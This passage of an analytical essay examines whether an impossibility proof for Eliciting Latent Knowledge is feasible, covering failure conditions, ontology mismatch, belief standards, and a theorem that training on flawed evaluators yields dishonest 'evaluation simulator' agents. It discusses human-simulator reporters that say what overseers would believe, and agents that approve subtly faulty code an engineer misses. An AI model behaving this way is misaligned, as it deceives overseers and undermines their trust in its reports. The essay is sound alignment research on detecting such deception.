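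*ELK Thought Dump*, an essay that relates ELK to ideas from philosophy, finds a similar problem in a definition by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On Nozick's account, a person knows a true claim if they believe it, would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. A predictor that sees someone push over the first domino in a row that nothing will disturb surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if someone held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so on one natural reading it fails Nozick's test. The essay therefore replaces "would" with conditional probability, which here means how often the predictor expects the last domino to fall in situations where it stays up. This gives the right answer for the dominoes, but it makes knowledge depend on which situations one counts and how likely each is.

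### The SmartVault with numbers

Suppose the predictor assigns probability 0.98 to "the diamond is gone", and the reporter outputs "the diamond is present". This should count as a failure if anything does.

A condition that covers it can compare answers by the predictor's own probabilities. Let *P*(*A*) be the probability that the predictor gives to answer *A* being correct. The strategy fails if the reporter gives an answer *A* although there is another answer *A*′ with

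*P*(*A*′) − *P*(*A*) ≥ 0.9

Here the gap is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so the condition holds. If the predictor had given "gone" a probability of 0.6, the gap would be 0.2 and the condition would not hold. "Present" might still be a bad answer then, but the breaker doesn't need that case. The condition must also cover a reporter that always answers "I don't know" and so never gives a false answer. One remedy is to treat a refusal as never correct, setting its *P* to 0. A refusal is then a failure when the predictor gives "gone" a probability of 0.98, since the gap is also 0.98, but not when the probability is 0.6.

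All of this assumes that the predictor has a probability for "the diamond is gone", and it may have no such variable. Suppose that it distinguishes three physical arrangements:

| What the predictor represents | Probability | By material | By appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon crystal on the pedestal | 0.02 | Present | Present |
| Glass on the pedestal, carbon crystal outside the building | 0.90 | Gone | Present |
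| Empty pedestal, altered camera feed | 0.08 | Gone | Present |

Answering the owner's question from these arrangements requires a map from the model's variables to human concepts. The map in the third column is based on what the object is made of and gives "gone" a probability of 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98. The map in the last column is based on what a person watching the video would conclude and gives it 0. The reporter's answer therefore counts as a lie under the material map but as truthful under the appearance map. The two maps agree on every training example if none of the examples contains a successful deception.

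The direct translator is the reporter that applies the right map, so the failure condition refers to what the builder is trying to find. This isn't circular in an impossibility proof, because the breaker can describe an instance, including its map, without giving the map to the builder. The Game of Life appendix to the ELK report describes an instance this way by stating which patterns of cells correspond to which objects. Definitions of secure encryption likewise refer to a message that the eavesdropper doesn't have.

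The breaker has to defend the choice of map. A cautious approach is to allow a set of maps and declare a failure only if the gap is at least 0.9 under every one. Adding maps makes a mistaken declaration of failure less likely, but it can also make the condition impossible to meet. If the set contains every map that agrees with the human labels, it includes the appearance map, and the reporter never counts as failing. The breaker therefore needs a reason other than the labels to exclude that map.

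### Ontology mismatch

The failure condition requires a map from the model's terms to human ones, but in an ontology mismatch nobody has that map. Sometimes a map clearly exists but is very long, as when the predictor works with atoms and humans think about solid objects. A predictor might instead forecast events from general principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues think one could still derive predictions about individuals from such principles, but doing so takes more than looking up a variable. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which people wouldn't recognise the model's internal variables as concepts at all.

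They have some hope that people would recognise the right map if they saw it. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe hand us the code. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might need only a few years to find which parts of it represent chairs and people, because the right correspondence would be obvious once found. But they aren't content with this hope, and want to describe how people would recognise the right map for any predictor.

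For an impossibility theorem, it matters whether a correct map exists but can't be found, or doesn't exist at all. If a correct map exists but is too complicated to learn, the condition makes sense, every strategy may violate it, and an impossibility theorem could be both true and important. If no map is correct, no answer about the diamond is the one the model knows, so the breaker can't show that a strategy has failed. A breaker who makes the predictor more and more alien to defeat stronger strategies may move from the first situation to the second without noticing.

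*ELK Thought Dump* tries two ways to define the map without relying on human labels. One is to look for a part of the predictor whose causal structure matches that of the thing it models. For example, in a computer model of a hurricane, changing the air pressure at one place causes a chain of changes like those in a real hurricane. This works for a model that runs events forward in time. But when a predictor infers from a video what caused it, the computation runs from effects to causes, so its causal structure no longer matches that of the events.

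The essay's other proposal uses a probability distribution over both the world and the predictor's complete computation. The translation of a computation is then the probability of "the diamond is gone", given everything the predictor computed. In the example, this should be 0.98. *ELK Thought Dump* considers this a useful target but points out two difficulties. The distribution must already cover the other ways the world might be built and what "diamond" would mean in each, so whoever constructs it has to solve a translation problem first. And if the distribution belongs to a perfect reasoner, the reasoner may draw conclusions that the predictor never drew. It would decrypt the thief's message and conclude that the diamond is gone, and the reporter would then count as failing because it hid something the predictor didn't know.

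### Border cases

The narrow version of ELK, which Christiano and colleagues also call narrow elicitation, excludes border cases. A theorem about ELK has to exclude them too, because a proof that no method can settle border cases would leave the narrow problem open. The border cases in their report are therefore a good test for the condition with a set of maps.

Suppose an AI builds a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. It counts as a strawberry under some reasonable maps and not under others, so neither answer is a failure, and Christiano and colleagues agree that ELK needn't settle this. Whether it came from a strawberry plant is much clearer. It didn't under any reasonable map, so a reporter that answers "yes" has failed. If the AI made the plant too, one can ask where that plant came from, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

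The ship of Theseus puzzle is whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. The report's version uses a chair. If someone swaps the chair at 7:05 for an identical one, then "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is plainly false. That sentence is just as false if they replace the chair one small piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06, even though maps may differ on whether it is the same chair. The condition gives the right answer in both cases, provided that the maps cover reasons as well as objects.

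This move from what a thing is to why it looks that way is central to narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues want to know why the people on camera look safe. Ordinarily, it is because they are safe and the cameras work. But the camera could be pointed at a moving picture, the people could be actors, or tiny computers could be controlling some of their neurons. Christiano and colleagues think distinguishing the ordinary explanation from all the others may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because people who stay safe can work out harder questions later. If a plan makes it unclear whether anyone is still alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and nobody needs a precise answer.

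Even explanations of why someone said something have borderline cases. If someone asks Bob for a random number and he picks 7 under the influence of tiny machines in his brain, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an explanation. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, a reporter that explains this by saying Bob learned it in school is unambiguously wrong.

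In one hard case, the overseers think that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever makes illness cluster like that. If a terrorist used the guest list to poison everyone on it, they would like the AI to say that it wasn't miasma. But they would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the human concept is too poor to support clear statements.

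The condition can misclassify a reporter here. On one map "miasma" refers to nothing, and on another it refers to flu viruses. On both maps there was no miasma at the poisoned party, so a reporter that says there was counts as a failure, although the authors would decline to call it one. To fix this, the set has to include a third map, on which "miasma" refers to anything that makes people at a gathering fall ill together. The formula doesn't determine whether to include that map, so somebody has to judge whether the overseers' concept is loose enough to allow it.

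### When a model has a belief

Philosophers have worked on related questions about language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal representation must be like before it makes sense to call it a belief. They set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
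- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: one method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein explain why accuracy alone doesn't show that a method detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes, small separate models that predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence is true. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth.

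Coherence alone is also too weak. People can test for it without knowing the right answers, since the number of stars in the Milky Way, for example, must be either odd or even. But many other properties are about as coherent as truth, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's example "believed by most Westerners". A probe that finds this property is in effect a human simulator, and it can pass tests of accuracy and coherence on every question that humans can check.

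Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and watching what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, this is evidence that it was relying on the belief. The test resembles the sixth and seventh items on the ELK list. Herrmann and Levinstein add that researchers don't yet have comprehensive tests of this kind, because nobody understands well enough how a model turns its beliefs into text.

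An impossibility proof could require a model to meet all four criteria to a high degree, because a strict test of belief leaves less room for dispute. Requiring uniformity is a problem, though. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because it makes beliefs easier for us to read, and they accept that a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way. A model with a messy ontology would probably do that, so a proof that required uniformity might exclude the models that make ELK hard.

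*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a looser standard, describing latent knowledge as internal features that track the truth while the model's outputs are tailored to what an evaluator can observe. This may be good enough for designing a training method, but it is too loose for a failure condition because the door-motor feature would count as latent knowledge.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. We have nothing close to a complete theory of when a physical system has a particular belief. Most theories look at information (what a state correlates with) or use (what the state causes). Theories based on information work fairly well for perception but less well for concepts like democracy, while theories based on use often leave open which of several contents a state has. Many theories now combine the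 two approaches.

The combination has worked in simple settings. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of each piece from its activations. When they altered the activations to represent a black piece as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. But they knew the true position of every piece when they trained the probes, and Chalmers notes that such knowledge is much harder to get in realistic cases. The SmartVault's owner doesn't have it for the cases that matter.

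Chalmers also discusses externalism, the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical makeup. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if everything inside their heads matches ours. If this holds for AI, two predictors with identical computations could have different beliefs because they learned in different environments. A map that takes only the predictor's internal state as input would then be incomplete, and the breaker would have to include the training environment in each instance. Chalmers suggests that descriptions that don't depend on the surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here", are often enough.

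The breaker probably doesn't need to decide whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers proposes a broader category of belief-like states, which even a thermostat could have, and the breaker can define failure in terms of those states.

### Asking for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center later tried to do without the word "knowledge". *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, its 2022 follow-up, starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. Researchers look for an explanation, *π*, of why the predictor's computation produces this pattern of images. For example, *π* might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. On a new input, they ask whether the diamond appears on camera because of *π* or for some other reason.

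If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the thief chose a fake that looks right, which isn't the usual explanation. The usual explanation fails even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because their arrangement can withstand small disturbances, but here a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. Testing whether the usual explanation still applies doesn't require translating the word "diamond" into the model's concepts, which makes the test attractive when the model's ontology doesn't match ours.

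The approach is more useful to a builder than to a breaker, though. ARC suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it keeps appearing for the normal reason. If so, checking that it appears for the normal reason guarantees that the diamond is safe, which is the kind of guarantee a builder needs. But the diamond could appear for an abnormal reason without having been stolen, since the owner might take it out between two frames, polish it and put it back. A breaker who used an abnormal reason as the failure condition would count an honest "yes, it's there" as a failure.

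The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of "explanation" either. It didn't expect to prove from a predictor's weights that diamonds stay where they are, and was looking for a weaker kind of argument that still counts as explaining the pattern. Once there is a formal definition, a breaker can look for cases where a model plainly treats two situations differently and no formal explanation separates them. Until then, the plan is open to the objection that it just redefines knowledge, since it stipulates that a model that knows about a theft can't be predicting the diamond for the normal reason.

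### Does the definition have to come first?

Christiano and colleagues were willing to postpone the definition. They argue that it is hard to predict what we want from a solution before we have a concrete case, and they list "defining honesty" among the problems they don't have to work on first.

*ELK Thought Dump* accepts that knowledge is notoriously difficult to define, but says that a solution may have to rely on a definition anyway. Later writing by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself gives this view some support. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that a precise goal could make it possible to automate part of the work by search and gradient descent, and could guide research even if it doesn't. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists "something to align to" among the ingredients that ARC's plan needs, meaning a mathematically well-defined function that scores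 outputs or states of the world, even if the function is too slow to use.

Christiano and colleagues seem to be right about the game itself. Each round produces one strategy and one counterexample, so people can examine the counterexample and decide whether the strategy failed. People can't judge every case in a proof that covers infinitely many strategies, so the proof needs a formal condition for failure. Friedl and colleagues supply one by defining honesty formally.

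A breaker might still avoid defining knowledge in general. The two-world argument has only two instances, and a person can inspect both. If the breaker can find a small family of worlds in which everyone agrees about what the model knows, the failure condition only has to be correct for those worlds. But people agree most easily about a model whose beliefs are explicitly listed with human-readable labels, and a builder could get an honest reporter for that model by reading the labels.

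## Which training strategies the proof rules out

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formally defined honesty and proved that a class of training strategies can't guarantee it. Their abstract and theorem describe this class differently, and the class in the theorem leaves out most of the methods that Christiano and colleagues turned to in 2021.

### A weather reporter as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues state their results in terms of causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three kinds of variables. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables are the agent's choices, and utility variables are its score. The diagram specifies how each chance and utility variable depends on the variables with arrows into it, but not how the agent makes its decisions. A policy specifies what the agent does given what it observes, so one can then calculate the agent's expected score.

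Suppose an AI reports the weather to people in a windowless office. Whether it is raining is a chance variable, *Y*. The reading of a roof sensor that is right 90% of the time is a second chance variable, *X*. The AI sees *X* but not *Y* and makes a report *D*. Its score *U* is 1 if *D* = *Y* and 0 otherwise. If it rains on 30% of days, the probability of rain given a "wet" reading is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, so the best policy is to repeat the sensor's reading.

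Changing how the variables behave gives a new distribution. In a dry season with rain on 2% of days, the probability of rain after a "wet" reading is only about 0.16, so the best policy is to report "dry" every day. Friedl and colleagues use "agent" to mean a map from distributions to policies. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if the policy it assigns to each distribution is optimal for that distribution.

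A training strategy consists of a score that depends only on variables the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that takes a starting agent and the data and returns a trained agent. The strategy solves ELK if it outputs a robustly capable agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about variables the developers can't observe, such as the rain outside the office.

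### Being right and being honest

An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. A weather reporter that repeats a mistaken "wet" reading on a dry day is honest but not truthful. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a football referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and so disallows a goal that they correctly reported as onside. The referee's decision is also honest but not truthful.

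This definition counts more cases as failures than one that requires a probability gap of 0.9. An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.51 and reports "dry" counts as dishonest, although few people would call that an unambiguous failure. To guarantee that the agent has a probability for *Y*, Friedl and colleagues assume that its model contains the same variables as the real environment, which excludes ontology mismatch. They also assume that the agent is never wrong about what it observes.

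Developers usually can't see an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. They can reward correct answers to questions they can check, and an agent that maximises its expected score on those questions will report its best guess. Economists use similar ideas to get honest forecasts and auction bids. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK requires more, because the agent has to stay honest when nobody can check its answer or reward it.

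Theorem 4.1 describes when honest agents are also right. It requires that the best policy differ between some distributions, as it did in the dry season, and that the agent's answer not affect anything in the world that its score depends on. For almost all environments that meet these two conditions, if the agent's observations determine *Y*, there is a level of capability above which the agent's best guess about *Y* is always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

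The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent's regret, which is the expected score it loses relative to the best policy. If the regret is at most δ under every mixture of local changes to the environment, the probabilities in the agent's model differ from the true ones by at most *C*δ for some constant *C*. When the observations determine *Y*, the true value has probability 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − *C*δ. If *C*δ is below 1/2, the true value is the agent's best guess.

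These assumptions are strong. The theorem doesn't cover the weather reporter, because a sensor that is right 90% of the time doesn't determine whether it is raining. It may not cover the SmartVault either, because the owner rejects plans based on the reporter's answers, so those answers change what happens to the diamond. For cases like that, Friedl and colleagues cite only a partial extension.

### Flawed feedback and perfect feedback

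Friedl and colleagues then add an evaluator to the diagram, which may be a person or an automated test. The evaluator's judgment of the right answer is *E*, and the agent scores 1 if *D* = *E*. An agent that always answers *E* is an evaluation simulator. In their example, developers train an agent to judge whether snippets of code are correct, and a human engineer is the evaluator.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the most likely true answer, given what the agent observes, differs from the evaluator's most likely verdict. An engineer who mislabels a random 10% of code snippets makes no learnable mistakes, because the correct label is still the most likely one for each snippet. An engineer who always approves code with a certain kind of overflow error does make learnable mistakes,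 and the agent gets its best score by approving that code too.

The last step of the proof seems to need more than the theorem assumes. An agent that shares the engineer's blind spot and approves the same code is mistaken, not dishonest. Friedl and colleagues exclude this agent by citing the result behind Theorem 4.1. But that result assumes that the agent does well under every local change to the environment and that its observations determine the truth. The formal version of Theorem 5.1 assumes only that the agent's policy is optimal on a training distribution. Adding the stronger assumptions should fix the proof, though the theorem would then cover fewer agents.

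Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some on another distribution. If a training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

In the code example, the training snippets are simple enough that the engineer always labels them correctly. After training, the agent also gets snippets from someone who hides faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

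| Snippet | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, works | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Simple, broken | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Hidden fault | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The proof compares two scores, *U*, which rewards the answer that is most probably true, and *Ũ*, which rewards whatever the engineer would say. They reward the same answers on the training snippets, so they have the same optimal policies there. An agent that is optimal for *Ũ* on every distribution is therefore also optimal for *U* in training. This makes it robustly capable, so an indifferent strategy may output it. On a snippet with a hidden fault, the agent answers "correct" and scores 0 on *U*.

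Lemma 1 generalizes this argument. Suppose two scores have the same optimal policies on every training distribution, but on some other distribution every policy optimal for the second score is very bad by the first. If a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable in training, it may output one that pursues the second score elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues do not quantify "very bad", but this hardly matters in the code example because the breaker can choose a distribution made up entirely of hidden faults.

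### What "may" means

Theorem 5.1 is about what every capable agent must be like, whereas Theorem 5.2 is only about what training may produce. Formally, the training algorithm is a map, so it returns one particular agent for a given starting agent and dataset. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either. Theorem 5.2 therefore puts no probability on a dishonest outcome. A strategy that produced honest agents in 999 runs out of 1,000 would fail by this standard, as would one that produced them every time if the developers had no way of knowing that it would.

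The assumption also already contains much of the conclusion. If a strategy may output any robustly capable agent, it may output the evaluation simulator, because the proof shows that the evaluation simulator is robustly capable even when the feedback is perfect. Christiano and colleagues had made essentially the same point about the direct translator and the human simulator. Theorem 5.2 also doesn't show that training would find the evaluation simulator.

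The abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy "that depends only on agent behaviour" produces an honest agent with certainty. But a strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. The formal definition allows any map as a training algorithm, including one that ignores the data and always returns an honest agent. Nobody knows how to write that algorithm, but because the definition allows it, the theorem would be false without the assumption of indifference.

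Gradient descent is a more realistic example. Its loss may depend only on the agent's answers, but from a given starting network it still reaches some solutions more easily than others. If it reliably found direct translators, and the developers had good evidence of this, the theorem wouldn't apply. Friedl and colleagues do include indifference when they restate the result in their conclusion.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* depends on a tendency of this kind. It proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, giving the model that quality as an input, and then asking in deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. If no ideal evaluator takes part in training, an agent that interprets "ideal" as "the best evaluator so far" gets the same training score as one that answers truthfully. The method works only if models tend to generalise to answering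 truthfully, and Theorem 5.2 implies nothing about whether they do.

### Penalties that break the tie

Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a solution seems to need information beyond the reporter's behaviour. They then considered strategies that add a penalty to the loss, based on the reporter's parameters or its computation. Since the two reporters tie on error-free labels, training should pick the one with the smaller penalty. Theorem 5.2 doesn't cover these strategies because they aren't indifferent. To defeat such a strategy, the breaker has to describe a world in which some bad reporter has the smaller penalty.

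Penalizing complexity might favor the direct translator, because it needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, while the human simulator must contain a whole model of how humans reason. A builder can widen this gap by training a separate reporter for a single question. The breaker replies that the dictionary can become more complex than the human model, as in the Game of Life example, if more layers of physics (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields) separate the predictor's variables from a question like "How many people are in the room?"

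Because of that example, this counterexample is probably the closest to a proof. It still needs a lower bound on the length of the shortest translator, because one that lists every cell of each object's pattern may be longer than necessary. Most patterns of *n* cells have no description much shorter than *n* bits, because there aren't enough short descriptions for all of them. But these patterns have to persist or move as objects, and a pattern that does so may have a short description, such as "the smallest one that moves diagonally".

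In one of Christiano and colleagues' more promising strategies, the reporter contains only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and the training process searches the predictor for something that fits them. This works only if those facts rule out the human simulator, and it is unclear whether any short list can.

**Computation time.** The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to do inference in the human Bayes net. But lookups take longer as the predictor grows. If the predictor has 10<sup>13</sup> variables and most questions depend on many of them, the direct translator could take longer to answer than it would take to run the human model.

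For a complete counterexample, the computation needed for human inference would have to stay fixed as the predictor grows. Exact inference can't meet this condition, because the world contains problems like reading an encrypted message without the key. But the simulator may not have to solve such problems to do well in training, since both reporters could fail equally on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever dataset on which the translator is faster, and they leave this strategy open.

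**Late variables.** The predictor can compute that a thief takes the diamond before it computes everything the camera will show, so a builder can penalise a reporter for using variables computed late. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip.

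The breaker's bad reporter saves time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond is safe or a human will believe that it is. A careful thief might first tamper with the camera so that nobody could notice a theft, and steal the diamond only after the tampering has worked. The bad reporter can answer "safe" at the moment of tampering, before the predictor has computed whether there will be a theft.

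The builder could try to rule out the human simulator by penalising anything that works with too many predictors. A direct translator might check whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would produce nonsense with almost any other predictor, while the human simulator works with many predictors because it needs only the predicted video. The breaker then proposes a human simulator that first compares the predictor with a memorised description and outputs nonsense if they differ.

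The predictor's description is easy to memorise if it is short, as it might be for a huge simulation based on a few physical laws. But a good predictor also needs information about which starting conditions are likely, including all its information about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this extra information is enough to make the builder's strategy work, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

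The builder can also check a reporter's answers for inconsistency across many inputs. In one example, some plans repeatedly access the same location in memory, which helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor models this effect and assigns tampering a 49% probability under such a plan. Humans notice the repeated access but don't understand it, and estimate the probability at 1%. The vault stops the thief only 1% of the time, so the predicted video shows a safe diamond about half the time, nearly always because of tampering.

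The human simulator doesn't use that knowledge. Whenever the video shows a diamond, the simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations. Overall, it gives each a probability of about 25%. If the two were independent, both would happen in about 6% of cases, but the simulator gives this a probability below 1%. A check for odd correlations like this one would penalise the simulator. In the direct translator's answers, the two events are independent.

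The breaker's reporter starts from the simulator's answers, searches for suspicious correlations and adjusts the answers to remove them. This requires identifying where the human model goes wrong, and a model twice its size might be enough for that. If the predictor is 10<sup>12</sup> times the size of the human model, the extra computation is negligible. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives honesty a large advantage.

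None of the five counterexamples has been proved. Each compares one honest reporter with one dishonest reporter, but a proof would have to show that some dishonest reporter has a smaller penalty than every honest one. A builder can also combine several penalties, and separate counterexamples to each penalty don't give a single world in which the combination fails. In a later post, the Alignment Research Center restated proposals by four other researchers and gave one or two counterexamples to each, which were also informal.

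### A proof that simplicity isn't enough

A theorem about a related problem covers a strategy that does have a preference. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an AI can work out what people want from what they do, given that people aren't fully rational. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume the AI already knows the person's complete policy π, so more observation can't help. The AI has to pick the right pair from all those with *p*(*R*) = π.

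Without further assumptions this is hopeless, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π. The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and three absurd pairs then do very well:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything
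- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

The proof starts from the simplest pair that produces π. A short program recovers π from this pair by applying the planner to the reward function, and another short program turns π into any of the absurd pairs. If these steps add at most *c* bits, each absurd pair is within *c* bits of the simplest one. A further short program negates both the planner and the reward function of any pair. So the theory that someone wants *R* and pursues it fairly well is about as simple as the theory that they want the opposite of *R* and pursue it very badly.

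The result depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the conversions are short. They also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't help. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the right pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reason is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

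One critic compared the problem with physics, where the history of the universe can also be split into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways. For example, the "laws" could ignore the initial conditions and list everything that happens. The critic said that if the argument works for preferences, it should also show that simplicity can't identify the laws of nature. Another reader thought the argument was stronger for preferences, because it would be astonishing if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove what they do.

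This dispute is mostly about the conjecture. If the shortest description of a person's behaviour does use the right planner and reward function, then that pair is also close to the minimum length, and judging by simplicity produces a near-tie rather than a wrong answer. A small difference in length can still make a large difference in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the reversed theory gets about a thousandth of the weight. The theorem limits the difference in length but doesn't determine which theory is shorter.

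The theorem doesn't transfer directly to ELK. The absurd pairs agree with the right pair about everything the person will ever do, whereas the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers outside the training set. The training labels would also immediately rule out a reporter whose answers were negated. But the ELK penalties lack a theorem of this kind, which starts from a definite preference and proves that the preference doesn't single out the right answer.

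### Looking inside the model

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what someone wants by looking at how they decide. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet, either to win his money or to flatter him by losing to him. If she wants his money, she looks at the cards and calls because she expects to win. If she wants to flatter him, she looks at his confident play and calls because she expects to lose. She takes the same action through different decision procedures. Looking at the procedure helps only if a variable that looks like Alice's probability of winning really represents that probability.

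The same caution applies to Theorem 5.2. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, so anyone who could read the agent's model would find *Y* and its probability there. A strategy that can't guarantee honesty in this easy setting can't guarantee it in general, so the assumption doesn't undermine the theorem. But the theorem doesn't show how hard it is to get honesty when developers can inspect the agent's model. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

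Some evidence suggests that this works in simple cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered a model's latent knowledge regardless of its answer.

Christiano and colleagues worry about cases where a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself. Someone looking for the concept can then easily read it into the network when it isn't there. Choosing between rival interpretations would require consistency checks and penalties much like those used in training a reporter, so the researchers regard interpretability and training a reporter as closely related.

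In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the researchers were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect the structure of the predictor's model, which is itself consistent, whereas the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that explains the video. A training process that could distinguish these reasons could favor the direct translator. The researchers had no clear counterexample, but they also hadn't defined a "reason", so a breaker had no precise proposal to find a counterexample to.

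## Which counterexamples the breaker may use

In the ELK game, the breaker may use any test case that is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. Christiano and colleagues use this rule to defend their simplest test case, in which the predictor does inference in a Bayes net. They think a real predictor would probably mix heuristics, deduction and methods that nobody has thought of. But it could do inference in a Bayes net, and they hold that a worst-case strategy must work if it does, however unlikely that is.

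They also argue that the simplification is harmless, because a messy predictor would probably still do something like Bayesian inference some of the time, and it would be odd if honest translation were possible for a messy predictor but not for a tidy one. The rule doesn't require either argument, so the fact that they make both suggests they would be less comfortable with a test case that was possible but looked nothing like what training might produce.

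For an impossibility proof, the rule describes the instance class *I*. Proving anything about this class is hard because nobody can list the physically possible worlds.

### How far "plausible" stretches

In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls a failure story plausible if it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the real world. He had to drop one of his own stories because it failed this test. The story was about a method that searches for models of the world that humans can understand and that also predict the data well. In the story, the AI predicts everything by simulating atoms, and reads its training data off the simulated computer that stores that data, so nothing rewards it for learning how the atoms relate to things people care about. But a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a physical world that includes the computer itself.

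A weaker version of the story survived the challenge. The AI has to reason about some things in broad terms, but those terms could be lower-level than human ones, or simply alien, which would bring back the same difficulty. Christiano thinks this version could probably happen. A challenge to a test case can succeed, but the repaired story is harder to refute because it is vaguer than the original.

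Readers asked Christiano how plausible a counterexample has to be. One pointed out that a loose standard would have him guarding against anything physically possible, while a strict one would cover only likely failures. Christiano saw no need for a firm line. He told another reader that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Elsewhere, a reader observed that one can always say that the developers overlooked some circumstance and the model failed there. Christiano wanted such a story to also explain what the model was thinking and why that led it to do harm. He conceded that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion, and the reader did not feel able to reproduce his judgement.

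When every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano may also narrow the rule by adding an assumption about the world that seems to make alignment possible and discarding the stories that violate it. This is sensible when looking for a method, but it means that *I* keeps changing, and a proof that depends on a discarded story no longer applies.

Without such assumptions, a worst-case analysis has to cover many strange cases. *Is ELK enough?* describes plans whose problems would stay hidden even from someone with a full solution to ELK, if the predictor belongs to a certain class of "lazy" designs. These designs are hard to exclude because they predict perfectly and efficiently, though there is no particular reason to think they are likely. The essay doesn't conclude that the problem is impossible, because in each of its examples there seems to be some question that would reveal what is wrong.

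### Does an improbable failure matter?

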